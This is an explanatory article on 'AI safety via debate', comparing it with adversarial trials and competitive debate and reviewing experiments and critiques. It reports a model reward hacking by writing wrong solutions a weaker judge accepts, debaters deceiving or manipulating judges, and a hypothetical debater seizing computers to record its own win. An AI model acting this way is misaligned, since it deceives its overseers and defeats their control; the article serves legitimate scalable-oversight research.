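# Where courts and competitive debate mislead as models for AI safety via debate

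## AI debate, trials and tournaments: the basic ideas

AI safety via debate, or AI debate, is a proposal for training AI systems by having them argue against each other before a less capable judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model. The judge picks a winner, and training rewards the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at the AI company OpenAI, put the proposal forward in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They compared it to legal argument and to competitive debate, in which speakers in organised contests argue a set motion before adjudicators. In all three, somebody who depends on the speakers hears opposing sides and then decides between them. People disagree about how far the likeness holds, and the disagreement is about the details of how each institution works.

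### Supervising answers that nobody can check

Much of the training of current chatbots relies on human feedback. People score or rank a model's outputs, and training makes outputs like the highly rated ones more likely. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), works only if people can tell good outputs from bad ones. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that when they cannot, RLHF trains a model merely to sound truthful. *Scalable oversight* is the problem of supervising AI systems on questions that the supervisors cannot check themselves.

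*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) lists four reasons people fall short as supervisors. Their quick judgments are biased. They may lack the knowledge a question requires, such as the medicine and law needed to decide whether an injury amounts to medical malpractice. Some questions, such as how to design the best transit system for a city, need more computation than a person can manage. And sometimes the right answer depends on how a particular community behaves, which its members may not be able to report correctly.

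Irving and colleagues arrange tasks by how much help the supervisor needs. In the simplest case, a person can show a robot how to pick up a block, and the robot can copy them. Hardly anyone could steer a simulated robot through a backflip, but a person can still see whether it landed one. On harder tasks, an answer may have a flaw too subtle for the person to spot. One could train a system to point out such flaws, but it may be wrong about them, and then somebody has to point that out too. Debate continues this process, with objections and replies until what remains is simple enough for the judge to decide.

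The problem already shows up in experiments. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems using scores from a weaker model (RLAIF is RLHF with an AI model giving the feedback). The scores kept rising, but the share of correct answers rose for a while and then fell, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that the weaker model accepted. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score through errors in the scoring instead of doing the task better.

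### The rules of the debate game

In its simplest form the game has five steps.

1. Both debaters see the same question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which debater won.
5. Each debater's reward is its chance of winning. Only one can win, so the game is zero-sum: whatever one side gains the other loses.

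For step 4, Irving and colleagues suggest giving the judge an instruction along the lines of "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a person asking where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, answers Alaska. The person, who is also the judge, finds this hard to assess on its own because they cannot tell whether a better destination exists. The other debater, Bob, answers Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge leans towards Bob. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, so now Alaska looks right. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one debater expects that no further statement will change the judge's mind, and resigns. If Alice has no reply about the expedited passport, Bali wins.

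The judge changed sides twice here, and each time might have thought the matter closed. The judge had not thought of the passport and did not know about the faster service, but could easily weigh these points once somebody raised them. The debate also left out a great deal, including Bali's beaches, Alaska's mild summers and every other destination. If Alice had answered Bali by switching to Hawaii, she would have lost, because Bali had already beaten her original answer. Irving and colleagues concede that this is unnatural in a human conversation, where people learn from each other as they talk, but they are interested in debaters that have trained long enough to open with their best arguments.

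That is also why one short exchange can stand in for a long one. All the possible debates about the holiday form a tree, with a branch for every statement that either side might make. If Alice had had a better objection than the passport, or Bob a better reply, they would have used it. So a single path through the tree, chosen by two strong opponents, is evidence about the branches that nobody explored. Similarly, a novice who could never judge the moves of two professional Go players can still count the score at the end and see who won. But if the debaters are bad at predicting which arguments will win, they take poor paths, and the verdict is then little evidence about the rest of the tree.

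Irving and colleagues make the idea precise by replacing the judge with a computer program H that runs in polynomial time, which roughly means that it stays fast as questions get longer. If H answers a question q directly, as H(q), it can solve the problems in the class P. If a single debater supplies an answer x and H only checks it, the question becomes whether there is an x such that H(q, x) accepts, which gives the class NP. If an opponent can then reply with any y, the question becomes whether there is an x such that for every y, H(q, x, y) accepts, which gives a class one level higher. If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, debate with perfect play can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

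For example, Alice claims a count of the primes up to a trillion and a count for the lower half of that range. If her total is false, then either her count for the lower half is false or the count it implies for the upper half is. Bob picks a false count, Alice has to split that half in turn, and after about forty rounds they are arguing over a single number. The judge can then catch a false claim about a trillion numbers with some additions and subtractions and one primality check. If Alice told the truth at the start, Bob has no false count to pick. Irving and colleagues call these results only analogies, because the theorem needs debaters who play perfectly and a judge who never errs.

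### The central claim

The case for using the debate game with real judges rests on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in the game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say that whether this is true in a particular setting is an empirical question. If it is, they hope that both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing strategy alone. They also hope that ordinary training methods can reach such an equilibrium, and that the resulting systems will be about as capable as systems without debate training.

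The claim could well hold for some judges and fail for others. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes debate as an amplifier. A judge who can follow a correction ends up better informed, while one who welcomes whatever confirms a prejudice picks the debater that supplies it. If so, there would be a threshold of judging ability, and only experiments can show whether people are above it.

The 2018 experiment used images of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole image, and one always argued for the true digit while the other argued for a false one fixed in advance. The judge, a third program, saw only the six pixels that the debaters revealed and had to decide which debater had named the digit correctly. The judge recognised 59.4% of digits from six random pixels and 88.9% when the debaters picked the pixels. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. The result supports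 the claim, but in a setting that favoured it, because a debater could choose misleading pixels but could not forge one.

Results from debates in language are more mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), copies of one strong model debated little-known scientific and technological developments, and judges gave their views before and after. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When language models judged, accuracy rose in some set-ups and fell in others. In one it rose from about 85% to 90%, and in another it fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop may be due to chance.

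### Training and use

The debate takes place during training. The verdict is the training signal, a score used to change the model's future behaviour. The usual method is self-play, in which a model improves by competing against copies of itself. Human judges are slow and expensive, so another model can learn to predict their verdicts and replace them in most debates. After training, the system can stop after step 2, giving its answer without an opponent or judge. The hope is that, having learned to expect a skilled opponent, it will still give answers that would hold up in a debate.

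In the Google experiment on mathematics, the same model wrote a solution as Alice and attacked it as Bob. The weaker judge voted eight times on each exchange, so if Alice got six votes, she received 0.75 and Bob 0.25. Kenton and colleagues found that with Bob included and the length of his objections capped, accuracy peaked about two percentage points higher than without him and then stayed high.

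Debate training can continue after a system is deployed, even if the system answers questions without a debate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), a plan from the UK AI Security Institute for arguing that a system is safe, continues the training during deployment because a system that was honest at the end of training might drift afterwards.

### A trial and a tournament round

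In an adversarial trial, the parties gather and present the evidence and a neutral judge or jury decides, whereas in the inquisitorial trials of much of continental Europe, the judge leads the inquiry. The dispute determines the sides, since a plaintiff sues or a prosecutor brings a charge, the defendant answers, and each lawyer argues for a client. According to *The Eight Stages of Trial*, a guide for jurors from the federal court for the Southern District of New York, the plaintiff in a civil case calls witnesses and presents evidence first, the defendant may then do the same, and the plaintiff may call rebuttal witnesses. Each side can cross-examine the other's witnesses. Witnesses testify under oath, while a lawyer's opening statement is not evidence. The judge rules on the law, including which questions the lawyers may ask, and the jury bases its verdict on the testimony and the exhibits,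 which are the documents and objects the court has admitted. A judgment follows, then a sentence if the case is criminal, and possibly an appeal.

The US Supreme Court's decision in *Clark v. Sweeney* (2025) shows how strictly the parties control the material a court considers. During a murder trial in Maryland, a juror went to look at the crime scene. The judge dismissed him, and the remaining eleven jurors convicted the defendant. A federal appeals court later ordered a new trial on grounds the defendant had never raised. The Supreme Court reversed that order because, in an adversarial system, the parties frame the issues and the court is a neutral arbiter of what they present.

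In a debating tournament, the organisers set the motion and usually decide which team will defend it. Depending on the format, the speakers may have had a season to research the motion or fifteen minutes to think about it. They supply their own facts and examples, and there are no witnesses. The adjudicators, often former debaters, decide which team argued better without committing themselves to a view on whether the motion is true. The winning team earns points or a place in the next round, and no action is taken on the motion.

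### Consultancy, the usual baseline

Michael and colleagues recruited twelve undergraduates from New York University's debate team, among others, to argue over hard reading-comprehension questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short quotes that the debate system guaranteed were word for word. To find out what the opponent contributed, the researchers also tested a version without one, called consultancy. A single consultant argued for one of two answers, which the researchers picked at random, so the consultant defended the wrong answer half the time. The judge could question the consultant before deciding. The consultant could write twice as much per round as a debater, so that the judge had the same amount to read.

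Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% of the time after consultancies. When the researchers replaced the human debaters with GPT-4, the difference disappeared.

Consultancy was designed as a worst case of RLHF, in which a person rates the output of one adviser who may be misleading them. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares the rater's position to that of anyone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer.

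Most later experiments kept consultancy as the baseline, though it may be too easy to beat. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, human judges gained nothing from a consultant. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found that debate beat consultancy on every type of task, but attributed this partly to the consultant having to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Compared with a judge who answered alone, debate had a clear advantage only where the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. So they also tried *open* consultancy, in which the adviser picks its own answer, and found that judges were as easily convinced by a mistaken adviser as by a correct one. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used open consultancy as their main baseline on programming and logic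 tasks. Adding a critic helped in three of their five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge and made no difference in the other two. A claim that debate beats consultancy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the consultant chose its answer or was assigned it.

On the points where the comparison with courts and tournaments is in dispute, the three institutions stand as follows.

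| | AI debate | Adversarial trial | Competitive debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Train a system to give true, useful answers | Decide a charge or a legal claim | Rank teams by how well they argue |
| Choice of sides | Debaters choose their answers in the 2018 proposal; experimenters often assign them | The dispute fixes them | Organisers usually assign them |
| Evidence | Debaters' statements, plus anything the judge can check, such as verified quotes | Sworn testimony and exhibits | Speakers' own facts and examples |
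| Cost of a false statement | Losing, if the opponent exposes it | Possible perjury charge for a witness, professional discipline for a lawyer | Lower marks, if anyone notices |
| Later dealings | Each debate is a separate game | Lawyers may meet the same judges and opponents again | Teams may meet the same adjudicators and rivals again |
| Unanswered arguments | Refuting one point can be enough to win | Judge or jury weighs the evidence as a whole | Silence on a point can cost marks |
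| Who decides | A person or a weaker model | A judge or jury | Adjudicators, often former debaters |
| Effect of the verdict | Changes the model's future behaviour | Binds the parties, subject to appeal | Changes the team's standing |

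## How proposals for AI debate have drawn on courts and tournaments

Irving and colleagues compare AI debate with trials and tournaments, but note in the same passage that it differs from them because the debaters choose their answers freely and the rules can let a debater win by refuting a single point. They still call debates between human adversaries "a useful analogy", because expert witnesses in court explain technical matters to judges and juries who have no training in them.

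In AI debate, the judge knows less than the debaters, just as jurors know less than the expert witnesses they hear. In a malpractice trial, one surgeon may testify that a bleed was unavoidable and another that any competent colleague would have stopped it. Jurors could not have settled this alone, but they may well follow the second surgeon when she points to the line in the operating notes where the patient's blood pressure began to fall. If laypeople can decide between surgeons, perhaps they can also decide between AI systems.

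Irving and colleagues use the analogy with courts as a source of hypotheses and design advice, not as proof that AI debate works. They write that a better understanding of when legal arguments "succeed or fail to reach truth" would help people design AI debates. They give no figure for how often courts get the facts right, and they expect to learn from the failures too. If researchers found that juries decided complicated medical cases no better than chance, the analogy would still serve its purpose, because designers of AI debate would know of something to avoid.

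People who write about AI debate have used courts and competitive debate as evidence that opposed argument leads to the truth, as a source of rules, and as a place to recruit participants for experiments. A weakness in one of these uses need not undermine the others. Courts could decide many cases wrongly and still have a sound rule about inflammatory photographs, and a tournament that has little to do with truth can still train excellent experimental subjects.

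### Human argument as evidence that debate finds truth

The researchers who developed AI debate have mostly not cited courts as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie, though courts would directly support that claim if they reliably reached the truth by hearing two opposed sides. Bowman (2023) comes closest to this argument in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on experiments at New York University and the AI company Anthropic. In his version of debate, the researchers assign the debaters their answers.

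An audience member objected that people who want the truth do not usually ask somebody to defend a position they disbelieve. They use something like peer review, in which a scientist makes a claim she believes and a reviewer looks for faults without having to argue the opposite. Bowman replied that such methods work because we can assume that people believe what they argue for. He does not want to assume this about language models, whose motives may be alien to us. He said this situation is closer to a criminal trial, which uses an adversarial procedure and "where everyone's motives are somewhat suspect".

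The comparison with trials is an argument for using an adversarial procedure when nobody trusts the speakers. It doesn't show how often that procedure gets the right answer, since trials could often be wrong and still be the best option. The judge in an AI debate is also in a weaker position than a juror. A juror usually knows what the people in court want. The defendant wants to go free, for example, so the juror can discount his denials. Nobody can be as sure what a language model wants. The rules of debate partly make up for this by rewarding each debater for winning, so the judge can treat every statement as coming from an interested party.

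Bowman and Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments while at OpenAI, also appeal to the wider record of human argument. When another questioner suggested that debaters would learn to hide their errors in the judge's blind spots, Bowman answered that a careful judge who has a fallacy pointed out repeatedly will probably learn to resist it. He conceded that people should not rely on debate if some flaws in human reasoning survive any amount of correction, but said that the foundations of science and democracy would then be in doubt as well. Barnes told Filan, the host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that if two equally matched debaters argue and people do not lean even slightly towards the truth, "it seems like we're kind of screwed overall".

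The reasoning behind both remarks is that science and public argument have made progress, so people must be able to tell better arguments from worse ones at least some of the time. This is weak support for AI debate in particular, because scientists have experiments, replication and decades in which to correct one another, whereas a debate judge may have one transcript and half an hour. Bowman also acknowledged a questioner's point that demagogues succeed.

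The record of human debate can also count against AI debate. Barnes says she once found the idea unpromising "given how dismal political debate is". She changed her mind because, as far as she can see, people have never tried very hard to design forms of debate that favour the truth, so the failures of existing forms are weak evidence about a form designed to do so. She doesn't appeal to courts, though she borrows the word "cross-examination" for a method of questioning saved copies of a debater. Courts are an awkward case for her argument, because the people who wrote the rules of evidence were trying to get at the truth. If trials still often go wrong, defenders of AI debate can't blame a lack of effort.

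Buhl and colleagues, whose safety case is the most detailed argument for debate so far, do not rely on evidence from trials or tournaments. They argue that debate will give a training signal that rewards what people want if three further conditions hold: training explores enough of the system's possible behaviour, somebody solves the problem of obfuscated arguments (long arguments with a flaw that neither debater can locate), and the human judgments are good. They rely on continued training after deployment only where no single mistake is catastrophic. They do draw on other industries, which have learnt to explain in a safety case how the safety technique works. A good record in the courts would not supply that explanation, because one could know that juries usually reach the right verdict without knowing why.

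### Rules borrowed from the law of evidence

A more practical proposal is to treat the law of evidence as a list of arguments that have caused trouble in court. Its supporters point out that trials have human judges and high stakes, as do debates used to supervise powerful AI systems. A mistake in a trial can mean prison or millions of dollars in damages. Election debates also have high stakes, but they put few limits on what the speakers may do and aim less at the truth. Lawyers have long dealt with advocates who badly want to win, and their rules are a record of what those advocates tried.

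The purpose of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, according to Rule 102, is "ascertaining the truth and securing a just determination". Under Rule 401, evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case even slightly more or less probable. Rule 402 admits relevant evidence unless another rule or law excludes it. Most of the remaining rules are exceptions to this. Rule 403 allows a court to exclude relevant evidence if dangers such as unfair prejudice or misleading the jury substantially outweigh its probative value, meaning how much it helps to establish the fact. Rule 404 bars a party from using someone's character to show that they probably acted in keeping with it on a particular occasion. Other rules restrict reports of what people said outside court, and attacks on a witness over past convictions or religious beliefs.

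These exceptions make sense only because jurors are fallible. An ideal reasoner would give each piece of evidence the weight it deserved and could never be worse off for hearing more. Real jurors give some things too much weight, and a debater trained to win can be expected to find out which. Supporters of the proposal suggest either training debaters not to make the kinds of argument that the rules exclude, or having a mediator screen out such arguments before the judge sees them.

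An invented case shows how a filter modelled on Rule 403 would work. Two debaters argue over whether a city should reopen a repaired bridge. The one opposed mentions that a bridge of the same design collapsed some years ago and describes the last phone calls of the people on it. Of the 400 bridges built to that design, the one that collapsed is the only one to have fallen in fifty years.

1. The mediator asks whether the argument is relevant. It is, because a collapse makes it slightly more probable that the design is unsafe, and safety matters to the question. So the argument goes to the judge unless there is a reason to stop it.
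2. The mediator estimates the argument's probative value. Say the judge had put the chance that the bridge is unsafe at 5%. One collapse among 400 bridges might justify raising it to 6%.
3. The mediator estimates the danger. A judge who is thinking about the phone calls might go to 30%. One percentage point of that rise is deserved and the other 24 are not, so the danger substantially outweighs the value.
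4. The mediator removes the phone calls and passes on the statement that one bridge in 400 has collapsed. The judge still gets everything in the argument that bears on the answer.

The filter is useful only if the opposing debater could not have corrected the judge by pointing out that the other 399 bridges are still standing. If the judge then drops back to 6%, the mediator was unnecessary. If the phone calls still influence the judge, who settles at 20%, the mediator has prevented a real error. Irving and colleagues prefer to deal with misleading behaviour after it happens. They suggest instructing the judge to punish it once the other debater has exposed it, even if the debate then fails to answer the original question. That suits a judge who stops believing an argument when somebody explains what is wrong with it, but Rule 403 is designed for people who are swayed even though they understand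 the explanation.

The second step is difficult because the mediator had to know that 6% was about right. In a jury trial, a professional judge with experience of many cases applies Rule 403 to protect jurors who have none. AI debate is meant for questions on which no person knows what an argument is worth. A mediator who did know could decide the debate alone, and one who didn't would sometimes throw out a good argument because it was vivid. This makes AI debate look weaker than a trial. The problem is smaller for rules that single out a type of argument, as Rule 404 does, than for a balancing test like Rule 403, because a mediator can recognise a description of someone's last phone call without knowing anything about bridges.

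It is also uncertain whether a ban on emotional appeals would help. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell ask which styles of debate people judge best, so that developers can restrict AI debaters to those styles. They guess that calm, factual statements would be easier to judge than emotional ones, but allow that the opposite could be true. Vinod Goel and Oshin Vartanian, whose study Irving and colleagues cite, found that strong negative emotions reduced belief bias, the habit of accepting an argument because one already agrees with its conclusion.

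In some respects, such rules would be easier to apply in AI debate than in court. When a witness gives an improper answer, the jury has already heard it, and the trial judge can only tell the jurors to disregard it. In AI debate, a mediator can strike a passage before the judge reads it. Researchers can also run the same debate with and without the filter and compare the verdicts, which no court can do with a real case. A rule against attacking the opponent's character would exclude no useful evidence in self-play, because the debaters are copies of one model and their shared character can't show which of them is right. In court, Rule 404 does exclude some useful evidence, such as a defendant's record of burglary.

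Even supporters of the proposal accept that the law of evidence deals with guilt and liability and may not carry over to other questions. A sharper objection is that nobody has shown that the rules became better at finding the truth over time. They may instead have become better at serving the legal system's other purposes. The people who changed the rules may also have been mistaken about which kinds of evidence mislead jurors.

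Defenders answer that truth is the declared aim of the rules of evidence and that their structure fits this aim. The test for relevance is very easy to pass, which makes sense if more information usually helps, and the duty to disclose information before trial is broader still. Most of the exclusions correspond to known errors in how people weigh evidence. On this view, other goals are mainly left to other parts of the law. Time limits on lawsuits bring disputes to an end, and guilt must be proved beyond reasonable doubt because people would rather let a guilty person go than punish an innocent one. A few rules of evidence do conceal the truth for other reasons. Clients can keep secret what they told their lawyers, and spouses have a similar protection, but courts read these privileges narrowly because they can keep courts from finding the truth.

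A courtroom rule can aim at the truth, fit a plausible theory of how jurors err, and still make verdicts less accurate. Without an independent record of what happened in each case, nobody would find out. A rule borrowed for AI debate is therefore a hypothesis to test in debates where the experimenters know the right answer. Developers would also have no reason to borrow legal privileges. Irving and colleagues propose the reverse of lawyers' confidentiality, giving each debater access to the other's internal activations, the numbers a network computes as it works. AI debate could be much stronger than a trial in this respect, because a deliberate lie would be easy for the opponent to discover, though not necessarily easy to refute.

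### Who enforces the rules

Researchers have arrived at similar restrictions without drawing on the law. Barnes suggests banning political arguments and any rhetoric that proves harmful, and appointing monitors, separate from the judge, to watch for anything suspicious. The debaters could also debate whether a statement used a dubious persuasive technique. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk by one of the researchers behind the New York University experiments, the speaker was asked whether training a good debater also trains a manipulative one. He said developers mostly have to rely on the other debater to point out manipulation. He added that judges could accept arguments only from debaters who were clearly acting in good faith under set rules of engagement, with the opponent helping to enforce them. He did not mention courts, but this is close to how a trial works, where a lawyer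 objects and the judge rules.

Barnes draws a warning from American policy debate, a school and university format in which a team will sometimes stop arguing about the motion and argue instead that the adjudicators have a moral duty to vote for it. In the case she recalls, the team claimed that a vote for its side would make policy debate seem more fun, which would be good for students. She doubts that a rule could keep such appeals out of AI debate, because when the question is what somebody ought to do, the consequences of choosing an answer are a legitimate part of the argument, and it is hard to say where the legitimate part ends. She worries that a debater might persuade the judge to abandon the instructions altogether, after which none of the other rules would matter.

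A jury trial is better protected against improper appeals than the basic version of AI debate. The trial judge can stop a lawyer who urges jurors to ignore the law, and the lawyer isn't trying to persuade that judge. In basic AI debate, the debaters try to persuade the same judge who applies the rules. Barnes's monitors would separate the two roles, as a jury trial does.

Rules for debate can also come from mathematics. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) belongs to a line of theoretical work that designs rules for the debaters and instructions for judging their arguments, then proves that the resulting game gives correct answers. Its protocol is for problems that are sufficiently *stable*, which roughly means that small errors in the supporting claims do not overturn the conclusion. The result holds in the worst case, and a debater's best strategy does not depend on what the opponent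 does. Nobody has proved anything comparable about Rule 403, but a proof covers only a judge who behaves as the theorem assumes, and the phone calls from the bridge would have no effect on such a judge. The legal rules address the ways actual people depart from that ideal, so the two sources could complement each other.

### People as stand-ins for AI debaters

Because language models could not hold a useful debate in 2018, Irving and colleagues hoped to learn from debates between people, in fields where the debaters had more time, information or expertise than the judge. Irving and Askell turned this into a research programme in which people play both debaters and the judge, so the experiments need no machine learning.

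Experiments on debate need somebody to argue for the wrong answer, and professions such as law can supply people with that skill. Irving and Askell note that most experts have no practice in constructing a misleading but consistent story, though they name law, politics and philosophy as possible exceptions. If the person arguing for the wrong answer does it badly, the honest side wins, and the researchers may conclude that honesty is the best strategy without having tested it against a skilled liar.

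Irving and Askell's informal trials showed how easily debates between people can make AI debate look better than it is. In one game, two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge cannot see, and one player has to lie about which animal it shows. Each player may reveal a single pixel. The honest player usually won, but Irving and Askell realised that the judge could spoil the game by giving each player fifteen seconds to name as many details of the picture as possible. People find it hard to invent details that quickly, but an AI system might have no trouble.

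They also held debates between experts in theoretical computer science. In the first, the layperson believed the liar after misunderstanding the question, which the honest debater had no way of noticing. In the second, the judge could ask questions throughout, and everyone who later read the transcript identified the honest debater. Two informal debates cannot establish much, but the change resembles a difference between tournaments and some courts, where the decision-maker can question the speakers.

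The New York University team hired competitive debaters because they were easier to hire than law students learning litigation, who Bowman told his audience would have served as well. He also said that competitive debate "isn't quite the same thing" as their experiment, so the choice implied no view about whether tournaments find the truth. The debaters came in for several hours a week over several months, and even so the judges confidently picked the wrong answer on 6 or 7% of the questions. Debates did save effort. They were 68% as long as consultancies, because a judge with only one adviser has to ask about everything that adviser might have left out.

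All-human experiments are better at showing that debate rules are bad than that they are good. In Barnes's experiments, people who knew physics debated before judges who mostly did not, recruited from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The debaters tried to win any way the rules allowed, and when a dishonest strategy worked, the researchers changed the rules. If a person can win dishonestly under a set of rules, a stronger AI system can too. But an AI system may also find dishonest strategies that people missed. When Filan asked how she could become confident in the rules, Barnes said that this was obviously very hard. She hoped for arguments showing that the rules prevent whole classes of dishonest strategy.

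The same asymmetry applies to evidence from the courts. If a kind of argument fools jurors when a lawyer makes it, it will probably fool a judge when a more persuasive AI system makes it, so the kinds of argument that courts have learnt to exclude are worth taking seriously. Jurors' ability to resist some other kind of argument is much weaker evidence that a judge could resist it from an AI system, because jurors have only heard it from human advocates.

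AI systems have since taken over much of the debating. The speaker in *Empirical Progress on Debate* reports that Akbir Khan, Dan Valentine and John Hughes had language models debate questions about stories, and that judges became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning. His own group found the same after training a model to debate. Humans are still needed mainly as judges, and he expects debate to require a great deal of judging, on the scale of what companies already invest in human feedback.

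Irving and Askell expect comparisons between debate formats to carry over to future AI systems better than accuracy figures do. Judges might be right 90% of the time under one set of rules, but that figure could fall sharply with stronger debaters. A finding that one set of rules works better than another is more likely to still hold. The legal rules suit this kind of test because researchers could keep the questions, debaters and judges the same and change only whether a mediator applies Rule 403.

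## Objections that the comparison is too favourable or too harsh

Comparing AI debate with trials can make debate look more or less reliable than it is. Trials have opposing advocates, but they also have sworn witnesses, documents that a party had to hand over, lawyers who could lose their licences, and jurors with a lifetime of experience with other people. AI debate copies only the advocates, so the comparison is too favourable if these other features produce most of a court's accuracy. It is too harsh if most of a court's errors come from faults that AI debate need not share, such as a defendant going to prison because his lawyer had no money to investigate.

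### Advocates without a courthouse

A court's success rate does not measure how much the advocates contributed to it. Suppose that in 80 trials out of 100, a document or a disinterested witness settles the case regardless of who argues it, and that in the other 20 the jury still has to guess after hearing the advocates. The jury will be right about 90 times. That is a good record, but the contest between the advocates added nothing to it. Without the documents and witnesses, the same contest would lead to the right verdict about half the time.

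Frankel, who had been a federal trial judge for nine years, wrote in *The Search for Truth* (1975) that the adversarial process "often achieves truth only as a convenience, a byproduct, or an accidental approximation". He pointed out that historians, geographers and doctors do not look for facts this way. An American lawyer must not knowingly break the law or take part in fraud, but has no positive duty to the truth. Within those limits, Frankel says, lawyers make reliable witnesses look unreliable, stop a line of questions just before an awkward answer, and shop around for an expert who agrees with them.

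These lawyers had careers to lose, and a judge supervised them. An AI debater caught lying loses only one game, so it might behave worse. But Frankel also blames the courts' own rules, many of which he thinks are well suited to keeping the truth from coming out, and AI debate doesn't have those rules.

There is also some evidence that having an opponent helps judges reach the right answer even outside a courtroom. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, consultants showed the judge 5.8% of the story on average and debaters showed 3.5%, yet judges were right more often after debates. If accuracy had depended only on how much of the story judges saw, they should have been right more often after consultancies.

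### A judge from 1800

OpenAI also compared debate to expert testimony when it presented the proposal, but a surgeon and a juror share much everyday knowledge. Critics have asked what happens when the gap in knowledge is much wider. In one thought experiment, a time traveller in 1800 has to convince a stranger that they spent the morning playing the video game Fortnite, while an opponent who knows as much as the traveller argues that they did not. The stranger has never heard of electricity, screens or the internet. The traveller would seemingly have to explain all of them, while the opponent would only need to cast doubt on one.

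Defenders reply that the traveller never has to explain everything. The traveller claims that electricity exists, the opponent attacks the part of that claim that looks weakest, and the traveller defends it with a narrower claim. After enough rounds, they may be arguing over whether two balloons rubbed on someone's hair push each other apart, which the stranger judging the debate can check. The stranger still doesn't understand computers, but the opponent had every reason to find a flaw, chose this point to attack, and failed, which is evidence for the rest of the traveller's account. The opponent gets only one attempt, so if it loses on electricity and then disputes the internet, the judge should award the traveller the win.

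The critic who devised the example accepted this reply and withdrew most of the original objections. These included the worry that judges might be lazy or partisan, which matters less when the judges are people trying to find out whether their own AI system is safe. The remaining disagreement was about deception. Suppose current physics is fundamentally wrong and both debaters know it. The honest debater has to defend a strange new theory. The dishonest one can argue from the textbooks and sound far more plausible, so a judge who stops early will reward that debater.

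Defenders concede this for a short debate. In a longer one, they say, the honest debater can first point out the failed predictions of the old physics one by one, then introduce the new theory once the judge has started to doubt the old one. The critic accepted this argument, and both sides agreed that the outcome depends on whether it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

That agreement is narrower than it sounds, because the defence treats an opponent's failure to find a flaw as evidence that there is none, and an obfuscated argument has a flaw that nobody can find. Michael and colleagues suggest that, in the worst case, judges could award a win only to a debater who has proved its own claim. They admit that this gives up some of the power of the original idea, and the traveller would then have to explain computers after all. The judge also has to understand the words in the final claim.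 Some concepts in advanced mathematics take years to learn, and the hope is that a judge can use a stated property of a mathematical object without knowing what the object is.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, made a more general objection in a comment on Ngo's *Why I'm excited about Debate* (2021). People's ability to tell good arguments from bad ones developed against human persuaders, so he expects it to hold only against persuaders of roughly that strength. He compares this to early search engines, which ranked pages by how often they used a word. That worked until people began repeating words such as "omelet" on their pages to attract visitors.

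Yudkowsky gives a simple model of how searching for highly rated things also selects for rating errors. A rating is a thing's true quality plus an error, and both are zero on average. If quality and error have the same variance, something rated 3 will on average have a quality of 1.5 and an error of 1.5. If the error has ten times the variance, something rated 11 will on average have a quality of 1 and an error of 10. So when some arguments are much easier to misjudge than others, a debater that searches very widely for arguments the judge rates highly will mostly find ones the judge overrates. A human lawyer also searches, but only among arguments that a person can think of.

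His example has one system and a person rating it, with no opponent to point out the error. Ngo agreed with the argument and gave it as one reason for wanting debate, which he hoped would let people reliably evaluate more complex arguments. He expects debate to fail eventually too, and hopes it will first help researchers find a better method, though he has no strong intuition about whether it will. Another commenter suggested having judges evaluate each step of an argument separately. The steps in a long mathematical proof need not be harder than those in a short one, so a debater would have less room to overwhelm the judge. It is not known whether arguments about ordinary questions can be divided this way.

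Some critics worry that a debater could bypass the debate, for instance by persuading the judge to run a program that takes control of the computers and records a verdict in its favour. An opponent offers limited protection, since it would gain by doing the same thing first. One proposed remedy is to shut the judge in a sealed room and end the debate when the judge leaves, so that the result is settled before anyone can run anything. Courts sometimes isolate a jury to keep outsiders from influencing it, but they do not have to fear that a lawyer's closing speech will give the lawyer control of the court.

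### Faults that need not carry over

Michael and colleagues are more optimistic about the differences. They describe the standard case for adversarial trials, that a zealous advocate on each side will bring out the best evidence, and then list five criticisms from Frankel, the law professor Keith Findley and the judge Jerome Frank: advocates differ in skill, they differ in resources, they can hide evidence until the trial to surprise the other side, trials cost so much that many defendants plead guilty instead, and partisan advocates distort the facts. Michael and colleagues answer that the same model can argue both sides, and that AI systems can hold long debates far more easily than people in a courtroom can. These answers work much better against some of the criticisms than against others.

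The objection that the comparison is too harsh is strongest on unequal resources, where AI debate has a plain advantage over a criminal trial. Findley (2012), in *Adversarial Inquisitions*, argues that the American criminal process can hardly test evidence, because the state has the police, the crime laboratories and access to the scene, while many defence lawyers have almost nothing. He cites Michael McConville and Chester Mirsky's finding that appointed defence lawyers in New York carried out an investigation in 27% of homicide cases and under 8% of misdemeanours. A developer can give two copies of a model the same documents and the same computing time, without depending on a legislature for funding.

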